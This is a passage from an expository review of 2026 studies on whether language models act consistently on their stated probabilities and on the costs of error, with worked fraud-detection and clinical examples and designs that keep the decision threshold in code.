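A model that departs from a stated probability may have a good reason, because the case details can contain information that the number leaves out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of illness and diagnoses 50 of them. If 30% of each half are ill, the model's choices contain no information beyond the stated probability. If 45% of the diagnosed patients and 15% of the others are ill, the choices reflect information that the stated probability leaves out.

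A probability passes the test if the model's choices add no information about the outcome once the probability is known. Statisticians call such a probability sufficient. The test doesn't require knowing how the model weighs different kinds of error, because those weights affect the model's threshold but not which patients are ill.

Yamin and colleagues applied the test to the same four tasks and four models as in the revealed-preferences study. The stated probabilities failed it in all 16 combinations of task and model, and recalibrating them did not help. But the gap was often small. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced squared error in predicting illness by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the other models. The improvement was statistically clear in only eight of the 16 combinations.

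The second test was whether choices shifted towards diagnosis as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly broke the pattern. Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model acted on its stated probability, because a model that misreported its probabilities skilfully enough could also pass.

The strongest newer models come closer to passing. Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability predicted these models' other answers more than 90% as well as all their remaining answers combined. The models' decisions also contained little information about outcomes beyond what the stated probability conveyed.

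Some of the mismatch arises because the probability and the decision come from separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times and give several probabilities after each attempt. About half the variation in these probabilities depended on the reasoning that preceded them. A model could therefore be consistent within each conversation and still appear inconsistent across them.

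Failing the sufficiency test shows a fault in the stated probability, but the decision may still be sound. In the example with 100 patients, the model's choices were more informative than its stated probability. An operator could run the same test on an orchestrator, using a detector's score in place of the stated probability. This would show whether the orchestrator departs from the score because it has useful information or simply fails to follow it.

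Suppose 1,000 payments each have a calibrated 15.4% probability of fraud, and the orchestrator blocks 500 and passes 500. If wrongly blocking a payment costs 100 and missing a fraud costs 1,000, the rule based on the score alone would block all 1,000. The table shows three possible results.

| Frauds among the 500 passed | Frauds among the 500 blocked | Cost of passing the 500 | Cost of blocking them instead |
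|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 77 | 77,000 | 42,300 |
| 60 | 94 | 60,000 | 44,000 |
| 25 | 129 | 25,000 | 47,500 |

In the first row, the orchestrator's choices contain no information, so it gains nothing by ignoring the score. In the second, it can partly tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones, but 12% of the payments it passes are fraudulent. That is above the 9.1% threshold, so it should have blocked them. Its extra information justifies overruling the detector only in the third row.

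The further a score is from the threshold, the stronger the evidence an orchestrator needs to move it there. By Bayes' rule, a 15.4% probability of fraud falls to the threshold if the evidence is about half as likely for a fraudulent payment as for a legitimate one (a likelihood ratio of 0.55). A 90% probability falls to the threshold only if the evidence is 90 times as likely for a legitimate payment as for a fraudulent one. Evidence that the detector has already used justifies no adjustment.

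## Whether decisions follow the costs of error

Operators often know roughly what each type of error costs but haven't worked out a threshold. If the prompt states only the costs, the model has to calculate the threshold, c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), and compare a probability with it. Several experiments test whether models do this, but all of them use the model's own estimate of the probability that an event will happen or that its answer is correct. They therefore don't show directly how an orchestrator would treat a detector's score.

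### Penalties for wrong answers

In January 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, introduced a test called RiskEval. Ten models answered exam questions under a stated scoring rule. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. Answering wrongly costs λ more than abstaining, and abstaining with the right answer in hand costs 1, so a model should answer when its confidence is at least

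λ / (λ + 1)

The penalty λ ranged from 0.1 to 100. The threshold is 9% at a penalty of 0.1, 50% at 1, 91% at 10 and 99% at 100. The prompt included the penalty but not the threshold.

The models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty, and they answered almost all the questions, even where they were mostly wrong. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, as it should not. A second prompt, which instructed the models to decide using their confidence and abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference.

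Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached the threshold. They divided the scores by 1 + λ so that large penalties would not dominate. The normalised score works out as

share of questions answered × (accuracy of those answers − threshold)

For example, when the penalty is 10, a model that answers every question and gets 20% right scores 0.20 − 0.91 = −0.71. The table shows results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three benchmarks, averaged over penalties of 10 and above.

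| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched the rule | Score, model's own decisions | Score, rule applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

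The rule raised all ten models' scores, by between 0.31 and 0.69. But every model still scored below zero, the score for never answering, though GPT-5-nano's score was only −0.004 before rounding. The rule can only be as good as the confidence it uses, and these models were badly overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of 85%, but its calibration error implies that only about 12% of its answers were right.

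Easy questions left little room for improvement. On school mathematics problems with the same high penalties, the rule changed scores by at most 0.02. It slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's scores because the model was underconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 81%, but it was right about 97% of the time, so the rule discarded many correct answers.

### What makes a model abstain

The wording of the option to abstain can matter far more than the stakes. Moon, whose small open models barely followed a stated threshold, also tested an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this instruction raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A sentence that permitted abstaining but gave no threshold produced 55% abstention, while stating the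 rule as point penalties produced 24%. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that the models were taking the cost of errors into account.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the models, after recalibrating their self-assessments on labelled questions. With a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy. With the abstention line, they answered only 7%, with 82% accuracy, and earned less. But when Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to a set about less famous subjects, using a threshold of 75% outside the models did worse than never answering.

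A reward for abstaining also seems to influence models more than a penalty for being wrong. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on factual questions with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under those payoffs, answering is worthwhile if

p − (1 − p) ≥ 0.4,

or p ≥ 70%. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moves the threshold to 99.4%, so the model should have given only answers it was almost sure of. Instead, the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to 29%. Abstaining was then worth more than even a correct answer, so the model should not have answered anything, but it still answered some questions. RiskEval gave no reward for abstaining, which may be part of the reason its models so rarely did.

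### One decision in eight versions

An orchestrator usually has to choose what to do about a case, not whether to withhold its own answer. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested such choices in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on topics such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and spam, and described each case in prose. For each case they used five pairs of error costs, with thresholds of 9.1%, 16.7%, 50%, 83.3% and 90.9%.

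They also presented each decision in eight ways, which never included the threshold. The table gives four of them for a threshold of 9.1%.

| Version | What the prompt states |
|---|---|
| Insurance | Protection costs 100; without it, the event causes a loss of 1,100 |
| Bet | The stake is 100; the net win is 1,000 if the event happens |
| Fee | Take 100 for certain, or 1,100 only if the event happens |
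| Cost ratio | Missing the event is 10 times as costly as acting needlessly |

Each version requires slightly different arithmetic. In the insurance version, protection costs 100 whether or not the event happens, and going unprotected costs 1,100 × p on average, so the threshold is 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%. A model that put the two stated amounts into the usual formula would get 100 / 1,200, or 8.3%, because it would count the premium twice.

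One case describes a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and has failed every first-year course. The model must estimate the probability that the student drops out and decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who drops out costs 1,000. The costs are the same as in the fraud example, so the threshold is again 9.1%.

Suppose the model estimates an 80% chance that a student will drop out, and that supporting a student who would have stayed costs 100, while failing to support one who drops out costs 1,000. Offering support has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800, so the model should offer support. If the two costs are swapped, support has an expected cost of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 and doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the model should not offer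 support, even though its estimate is the same.

A model can state a probability of 80% and then choose the wrong action for that probability. It can also change its estimate when the prompt mentions costs, even though nothing about the student has changed. For example, if its estimate rises from 80% to 95% under the reversed costs, it will offer support, which is consistent with the new estimate because the threshold is 90.9%. Yamin and colleagues measured these two errors separately. They asked for the probability five times without mentioning costs, averaged the answers, and compared the average with the probability the model stated when it made its decision.

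The tests covered six small open Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When the models had to answer directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response. The larger models were hardly better than the smaller ones. The stated probability also shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points when the payoffs appeared, after allowing for random variation between repeated answers. A shift that large would be more than enough to reverse the decision about the student.

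### Step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning

Step-by-step reasoning fixed much of the first error for the larger models. When prompted to estimate the probability, work out the expected value of each option and choose the better one, Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions. The three smaller models still did so in 15% to 50%, even when the prompt included worked examples. Reasoning did less to stabilize the probabilities, which still shifted by 10 to 27 points.

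Yamin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples that paired a model's own average estimate, made before it saw any costs, with the action that minimises expected cost at that estimate. The training did not use the true outcomes, so it could make a model's decisions consistent with its estimates but was not designed to make the estimates more accurate. A model that gave every student a 50% chance of dropping out could score perfectly if it always chose the action with the lowest expected cost at 50%.

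After being trained to answer directly, models contradicted themselves less often, and their probabilities shifted by only 2 to 12 points when costs appeared. The improvement in decisions carried over to subjects left out of the training, but less well to new ways of describing the payoffs. When the training had left out a whole type of description, such as insurance-like or support-like choices, 16% to 43% of decisions were still inconsistent.

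Training on step-by-step examples worked best on familiar versions of the task, where the three stronger models made errors in fewer than 2% of decisions. On unfamiliar types of payoff, three of the six models did worse than they had with a step-by-step prompt before training. They seem to have learned partly the general rule and partly how to handle particular formats. An operator who fine-tunes a small orchestrator on one way of stating costs should therefore keep that wording or retest the model with any new wording.

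### When one of the costs is missing

Many instructions don't state the costs of error. An orchestrator told to "block risky payments" cannot derive a threshold, however good the fraud score is. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models detect missing costs by replacing one or both costs in half of the cases, each with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the student example, the sentence about the cost of unnecessary support became a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes.

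The prompt then gives the cost of a missed dropout, 1,000, but not the cost of needless support. If needless support costs 100, the threshold for offering support is 9.1%, and if it costs 9,000, the threshold is 90%. The model should report a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. The prompt included an explicit question about which costs were missing, but an ordinary instruction to an orchestrator would not.

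| System | Correctly identified the missing costs | Fully correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 11–43% | At most 30% |
| Untrained, step by step or with a worked example | At most 87% | About 70% for larger models |
| Fine-tuned, direct answer | 85–99.7% | 78–94% |
| Two-stage system | Same as the row above | 88–99% for five of the six models |

When a case gave both costs, a fully correct response also required a decision that matched the stated probability. Half the cases were complete, so a model that always reported nothing missing would have identified the situation correctly 50% of the time. All six untrained models did worse than that when they answered directly.

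In the two-stage system, one fine-tuned model checks whether both costs are present. If either is missing, it reports its probability, names the missing cost and stops. Otherwise it passes the case to a second model, which Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned to reason step by step on complete cases only. For the smallest Gemma model, the two-stage system was up to two points less accurate than the single fine-tuned model.

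All of the gain came from the second stage, because both systems used the same model to check for missing costs. In cases that included both costs, the single model misapplied them 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 2% to 18% for the specialist. The single model evidently made worse decisions because it had to check the information and decide in the same short answer. Once the first stage confirms that both costs are present, a few lines of code could do the second stage's arithmetic.

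### More evidence, more action, almost the same probability

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) gave models a decision with no error costs. A client asks whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. The model can give a probability, search the web or decline on the grounds that nobody can know. Aggarwal tested 12 frontier models on 40 such cases, half in which the price rose and half in which it fell.

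The models gave a forecast in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, 14.8% with two past prices, and 54.0% with a full panel of genuine market indicators. Between the question alone and the full panel, the average distance of the stated probability from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. If the models had decided whether to forecast by applying a fixed threshold to that probability, such a small change could have raised the share of forecasts this much only if many cases lay close to the threshold. The panel more likely affected the decision in another way.

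A second experiment tested whether the information in the panel mattered. Across 24 cases, models gave a forecast 24.5% of the time when they saw a short summary and 37.6% of the time when they saw a full genuine panel. When Aggarwal replaced every number on the full panel with one from a different date, the share was 36.8%. The panel with the wrong numbers therefore raised the share by 12 points, about as much as the genuine panel did. The first experiment, which found a 48-point swing, used genuine data.

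The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Four of the 12 never gave a forecast in the versions with genuine figures, although one of them mostly produced unreadable output. Both OpenAI models and Gemma gave a forecast nearly every time, whatever information they were given. Most of the effect came from three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gave a forecast in 4% of cases with the short summary and 63% with the full panel.

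Whether these forecasts were mistakes is less clear than Aggarwal suggests. Aggarwal counted any forecast as a commitment, even one of 52%. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% counted, the share of commitments with the full panel would fall from 54.0% to 7.5%. Telling a client that the chance is 52% does little harm if the client treats it as 52%. The prompt also stated no penalty for being wrong, so by the standard of Yamin and colleagues' test, the models lacked the information to judge whether answering was worthwhile. The forecasts were still poor, with a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

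The models could recognise the problem when prompted to look for it. When Aggarwal instructed them to judge first whether the question was knowable, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and the share of forecasts fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced the share only to 47.6%.

Fine-tuning also worked. After Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, it gave no forecasts on the original 40 cases. But when the required format left no room for reasoning, accuracy on questions that the panel did answer fell from 89–99% to 46–78% across the trained versions. Small models in Yamin and colleagues' experiment also did worst when they had to answer directly. Requiring an orchestrator to reply with only a structured verdict may therefore remove the step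 that lets it weigh the decision.

Similarly, an orchestrator might block more often when a fraud alert includes a long, professional-looking list of details than when it gives the same score alone, even if the details add nothing. Aggarwal's experiment makes this plausible but did not test it, because the models had no score to act on.

### Contracts that models could refuse

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) came to a more favourable conclusion. The study offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families nine programming contracts in a row. Before each one, the model stated its chance of writing correct code and accepted or declined. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, so a contractor maximising expected profit should accept any job with at least a 50% chance of success. The models had to decide without reasoning first.

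Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences, choosing the jobs so that each model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

For each model and each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the stated probability that best separated accepted jobs from declined ones. These thresholds predicted nearly all of the decisions. They conclude that the models were approximately rational, given their own estimates.

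The thresholds were generally above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. A threshold of 70%, for example, would mean that losing a dollar matters 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as much as gaining one. But a model that only maximises profit could make the same choices if it discounts its own stated probabilities because they are too high. The prompt's instructions to decline any contract the models weren't confident about, and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, could also explain the choices.

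The models decided consistently but did not get good results, because their estimates were wrong. Every model kept predicting success in more than half of the jobs, even after failing at about half of those it had tried. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting about half of the jobs by the fifth contract. Its profits rose mainly because it accepted fewer jobs, since it had barely improved at telling which ones it could do.

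### Why the results differ

The contract experiment never changed the costs, so it can't show whether decisions follow them. Barkan and colleagues fitted each threshold to the decisions it was meant to explain, so any model that consistently prefers jobs with a higher stated chance of success will fit well. A model that accepts every job above 70%, whatever the stakes, would pass this test and fail RiskEval, where the right threshold ranges from 9% to 99%. The two findings are therefore compatible, since a model can act consistently on its probabilities and still ignore the costs of its errors.

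The task also matters. In the emergency-triage study described earlier, GPT-5-mini caught many more emergencies once the prompt stated the costs. In RiskEval, its decisions at high penalties matched the rule only about a quarter of the time, and in *I-CALM*, a hundredfold increase in the penalty hardly affected the quality of its answers. The triage task was to choose between actions for a patient, whereas the other two involved holding back an answer of its own, and RiskEval's prompt also included an instruction to provide its best answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that training methods or public leaderboards may be responsible. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers does not reward abstaining.

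Differences between models explain some of the rest. Yamin and colleagues' six models are small, and the strongest results in their experiment came from larger models that could reason before deciding. Smolin and Wilder's most capable models came close to the instructed thresholds. A simple formula fitted to these models' decisions under two ways of presenting the stakes predicted their decisions under a third almost as well, which suggests that capable models treat a threshold, a pair of costs and a bet as the same problem. But reasoning alone isn't enough. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning turned on matched the rule in only 12% of its high-penalty decisions on RiskEval's hardest benchmark, the lowest share of the ten models.

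Deciding whether to block a payment is more like triage than like an exam. The evidence suggests that a capable orchestrator with room to reason and both costs in the prompt will usually shift its decisions in the right direction when the costs change. A small model that must answer immediately is much less reliable. An operator can test a particular system quickly by holding the score fixed and changing one cost. In the fraud example, where the costs are 100 and 1,000, the orchestrator should block a payment that has a 15.4% probability of fraud. If a missed fraud costs only 500, the threshold rises to 16.7% and the payment should go through.

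## Keeping the decision rule in code

If a language model misapplies thresholds, code can apply them instead, without error. In RiskEval, applying the rule afterwards improved every model's score. An operator can also take the probability from a narrow model, so that the language model handles only text.

For the fraud example, such a system could work in five steps:

1. The language model reads the case notes and the customer's messages and fills in a fixed form, for example with the delivery country and whether the customer has reported the card lost. It enters "unknown" for anything the text doesn't mention.
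2. A validator, which is ordinary code, checks each entry, converts units and currencies, and discards impossible values.
3. The fraud detector computes a score from the form, and code corrects the score for the company's base rate.
4. Code compares the corrected probability with the cost-based threshold and returns the action.
5. The language model explains the result, or asks for a missing fact if code has found that the answer could change the action.

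The language model can still make mistakes in the first and last steps. But it can't change the threshold, and it can influence the probability only through the form.

### A classifier for suspected appendicitis

Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, built a system like this for children with suspected appendicitis. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, reads a note and fills in a form with 36 entries. The validator checks that values are plausible, for example that the child's temperature is between 35 and 42 °C, and marks anything outside the range as missing. Moving such a value to the nearest limit instead would turn a normal temperature recorded as 98.6 °F into a fever of 42 °C. A classifier made of decision trees, which can handle missing values, then computes a risk score, and the language model puts the score and the checked entries into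 a report for the doctor.

Bateni and Abdolali trained the classifier on 580 patients from a hospital in Regensburg. They tested the system on 202 other patients from Regensburg and 301 from a hospital in Düsseldorf. For comparison, they also used several language models to produce yes-or-no answers from the same notes.

| System | Regensburg: missed cases (of 86) | Regensburg: false alarms (of 116) | Düsseldorf: missed cases (of 230) | Düsseldorf: false alarms (of 71) |
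|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with classifier | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| o3-pro | 7 | 43 | 67 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |

In Regensburg, the combined system made fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-5.5, although its language model is far weaker. However, the classifier was trained on data from 580 local patients and the language models were not, so the result reflects the local training data as well as the design.

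In Düsseldorf, the system missed 63 fewer cases than GPT-5.5 but raised 33 more false alarms. That is better if a missed case is more than about half as bad as a false alarm, as it surely is. Treating every child as a case would have avoided the system's 15 missed cases and added 28 false alarms. The hospital would have done better that way if a missed case is more than about 1.9 times (28 / 15) as bad as a false alarm. In Regensburg, using the system was better than treating every child as a case unless a missed case is more than 44 times as bad as a false alarm.

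Bateni and Abdolali also swapped the two halves of each note. In Regensburg, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, while the system's fell from 85% to 81%. In Düsseldorf, the swap raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 71% to 80%, above the system's 76%. The order of the facts should not affect the result, and it affected the system less than GPT-5.5, though the system still used a language model to read the notes.

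The classifier was right for 89.5% of the Regensburg patients when it used the hospital's original tables, about four percentage points more than when it used the notes. Some of the difference came from the notes themselves, which Llama 3.1 8B had written from the tables. In a sample, 3.4% of the details were wrong or missing. Real notes, with abbreviations and typing errors, would probably be harder to read. The form also includes the length of the hospital stay, which a doctor deciding at admission can't know, so the system may do worse in practice.

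### Asking only about facts that could change the decision

The appendicitis classifier accepts missing values, but many systems treat a finding that the notes don't mention as normal. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tests a safer approach on six clinical risk scores. A language model marks each finding as present, absent or unknown, and must support each claim with an exact quote from the notes. Code rejects any claim whose quote isn't in the notes, then calculates the lowest and highest scores that are still possible.

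The HEART score for chest pain, for example, counts 0 to 3 points as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. Suppose the notes establish 2 points, and the only unknown is a blood test for troponin, which is worth 0 to 2. The total could be from 2 to 4, which spans two risk categories, so the system asks for the result. If the notes establish 0 points, the total can't exceed 2, so the patient is at low risk whatever the test shows and the system doesn't ask for the result.

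Vera Zúñiga compared four policies on 1,200 invented emergency cases, with a simulated clinician answering questions. In the noisy version, the clinician could not answer 10% of the questions and answered another 5% wrongly. One policy was an agent, Claude Opus 5.5, which read the notes itself and could ask questions and run the calculator. The other three used the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to read the notes.

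| | Ask about every unknown | Ask only if it matters | Treat unknown as normal | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per case | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Correct risk category | 99.4% | 99.4% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Category too low | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Correct category, noisy clinician | 87.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.5% |
| Answered too early, noisy clinician | 0% | 0% | 38.7% | 2.7% |

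Calculating the possible scores halved the number of questions without reducing accuracy. Treating unknown findings as normal put about one in twelve patients in too low a category. This policy appears to do best with the noisy clinician only because abstaining counts as an error and it rarely asks a question that could go unanswered. When it gave an answer, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with about 97% for the two policies that ask about unknowns.

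The agent was as accurate as the fixed procedure when the clinician was reliable. On untidy notes, the agent was slightly better (99.8% against 98.6%) because Haiku misread more of them. The main advantage of the code is that it never answers before the evidence settles the category. It also works with a small model, reaching 99.8% accuracy with Qwen3.5-9B reading the notes on a laptop. Qwen overlooked 17% of the findings that the notes explicitly ruled out, but it marked them as unknown, so the system asked about them if they mattered.

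The choice of policy for unknown findings would matter more on real notes. Of 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category, and only 13% did for the HEART score. Treating unknown findings as normal gave the right category for 69% of the reports.

A fraud system can use the same method by running the detector with each possible value of a missing input. If the resulting fraud probabilities range from 12% to 30%, they are all above the 9.1% threshold, and code can block the payment immediately. If they range from 5% to 20%, the missing value could change the action.

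### Risk scores that change with irrelevant details

An operator could skip the narrow model and have the language model fill in the form and then estimate the risk itself. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) tested how stable such estimates are. The researchers invented 50 psychiatric patients, each described by 15 relevant facts, and had four language models score the risk that each patient would need hospital care. They then added up to 50 details, such as eye colour or a favourite film genre, in batches of five. They repeated each test five times with each of four prompt versions, for a total of 44,000 runs.

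The scores moved most when the first five details appeared. Some of that jump would occur even if the details had no effect, because Panda and colleagues measured absolute differences between averages of five answers, and such averages differ somewhat by chance. A shift that keeps growing as more details arrive is better evidence of an effect. After correction for multiple tests, that growth was statistically clear in eight of the 16 combinations of model and prompt: all four prompts for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 70B, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

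The models also listed how much each fact had contributed to the score. In some answers, having a driving licence raised the risk by 0.5, speaking two languages lowered it by 0.5, and giving blood lowered it by 0.2, about as much as some clinical facts. These lists may not reflect how the models arrived at their scores, and some of the added details, such as exercise and relationship status, could have a real connection with mental health. But a patient's brand of phone should not change the score, and it can't if the score comes from a narrow model that doesn't take it as an input.

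### A small model that decides when to act

A separate scoring model can also use less compute. An assistant that monitors someone's computer activity has to decide after every event whether to offer help, and calling a language model each time is slow. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make this decision. It links each event to the files, applications and web pages involved, then returns a probability that help is needed and a ranked list of relevant items. If the probability is at least 0.5, code passes the list to a language model, which writes a suggestion.

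The small model ranked events better than the language models that Liu and colleagues trained for the same decision. Its AUROC for identifying events that warranted help was 0.738, compared with 0.668 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.644 for Qwen3-8B. It took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, while the Qwen models took 40 and 79 milliseconds respectively. Both Qwen models are small for language models, so the comparison doesn't show how well a frontier model would rank the events.

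Across 14 language models, the full system raised the F1 of the suggestions by an average of 16.7 points. Little of that gain came from deciding when to act. Calling the language model after every event, with everything else unchanged, lowered F1 by 3.2 points, while replacing the list of relevant items with random ones lowered it by 8.6. When the language models had no list and decided for themselves whether to make a suggestion, F1 was 12.7 points lower on average, but only 2.8 lower for GPT-5.4.

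The probabilities were badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.336. At a threshold of 0.5, the small model called for help after about 81% of the test events, although an automated judge found that only about 34% needed it. Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, here about 3.27. This reduced the ECE to 0.227 but changed no decisions, because it moves scores towards 0.5 without moving any across it. Temperature scaling also can't correct for a different base rate, because that requires adding a constant to the log-odds. The judge labelled 55% of the events used to fit the scaling as needing help, compared with 34% of the test events.

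Liu and colleagues used one threshold for all 14 language models. To test how well a threshold transfers, they chose the best one for four of the models and applied it to a fifth. Averaged over five models, F1 was 0.4 points lower than with a threshold tuned for each. This makes sense because the probability that help is needed depends on the user's activity, not on which model writes the suggestion. But all the models were tested on the same events, so the test doesn't show that one threshold would suit different users. F1 also doesn't measure how disruptive an interruption is, which would differ between a surgeon and someone reading the news.

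### A language model that helps write the rule

A language model can also contribute before the system handles any cases. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, in which language models help design a checklist that doctors can use without a computer. One language model proposes yes-or-no rules in a restricted format, such as "lung function is at most 50% of the expected value". It receives summary statistics but no patient records. Code tests each rule on patient data and keeps those that help predict the outcome and don't largely duplicate one already kept. A second language model removes rules that make no medical sense, and a third combines some of the rest into a short checklist, which code tests again. Each rule that applies adds one point, and code chooses how many points count as high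 risk.

On eight hospital prediction tasks, with GPT-5 as the language model, the checklists averaged an AUROC of 0.71. Logistic regression reached 0.72, but its weighted sums are hard to work out at a bedside. When a language model wrote the checklist and no code tested it, the average fell to 0.59, so medical knowledge wasn't enough to find good rules without data.

Each rule counts for one point, but overlapping rules can give a fact more weight. In a checklist for cystic fibrosis, lung function at or below 50% of the expected value scores one point, and lung function at or below 30% scores another. Two points mean high risk, so any patient at or below 30% is rated high risk on lung function alone.

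Code chooses the cut-off that maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This implicitly treats missing 1% of the patients who have the outcome as equal to raising a false alarm for 1% of those who don't. If 5% of patients have the outcome, the others outnumber them 19 to 1, so one missed case counts as much as 19 false alarms. An operator who knows how bad each kind of error is should have the code choose the cut-off that minimises expected loss instead.

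### A record of each decision

Code that makes the decision can also save everything needed to reconstruct it. The table shows an invented record for a payment that scored 0.80 on the detector calibrated on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 14 of 15 known, each with its source; age of device unknown |
| Model version | Fraud detector 3.2 |
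| Score | 0.80, with a 90% interval from 0.74 to 0.85 |
| Calibration population | Card payments, September 2026, 50% fraudulent |
| Base rate | 2% of the company's payments, October 2026 |
| Probability of fraud | 7.5%, with a 90% interval from 5.5% to 10.4% |
| Error costs | 100 for a wrongly blocked payment, 1,000 for a missed fraud |
| Threshold | 9.1% |
| Action under the rule | Pass |
| Overruling | Block |
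| Reason for overruling | Customer reported the card stolen at 14:02, after the detector's data ended |
| Outcome, added later | Fraud confirmed by the customer |

The interval for the probability includes the threshold, but the rule still passes the payment because the expected costs depend only on the 7.5% estimate. The interval shows that the decision is close and that another fact could easily change it.

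The record also limits what the language model can put in its explanation. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) recommends leaving out any number that a reviewer can't trace to a deterministic calculation. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (Dou and Cao, 2026) applies a similar principle to fraud scores. Code finds ten past payments that resemble the one in question but have clearly different scores. It then uses SHAP, a standard method for dividing a score among a model's inputs, to find which inputs account for the difference. The language model must cite evidence by its identifier, and a validator rejects explanations that the evidence doesn't support.

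Dou and Cao ran GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated payments, 900 times with this procedure and 900 times without it. All 900 explanations written with the procedure passed the validator. Without it, the model used SHAP in only 53% of runs and compared the payment with suitable other payments in 2%. The experiment's design accounts for part of that gap, because the model had no instructions about SHAP or comparisons in the runs without the procedure. The experiment shows that the procedure makes explanations consistent and traceable, but not that fraud analysts find them more useful.

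One example shows why the choice of comparison matters. The model was asked why a payment that scored 0.93 differed from similar ones. On its own, it chose to compare the payment with others that also scored about 0.93, and it named the amount as the main reason. But when the comparison was with payments that scored about 0.38, the customer's average spending accounted for most of the difference. The amount explained little because it had raised those scores too.

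### Errors that pass the checks

A validator catches an impossible temperature such as 98.6 °C, but not a plausible 37.9 °C miscopied from a note that says 38.9 °C. Bateni and Abdolali acknowledge this weakness. Vera Zúñiga's requirement for an exact quote catches invented findings, but a language model can still quote a value from an earlier visit. In 5% to 7% of the real case reports, extraction errors led the code to exclude the true risk category.

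One remedy is for the system to ask the clinician to confirm any value that the language model is unsure of and that could change the decision. In Vera Zúñiga's test, confirming values with a calibrated confidence below 0.9 took about 18 questions over 1,200 cases and caught nine errors. Raising the threshold to 0.99 caught 19 errors but took about 990 questions.

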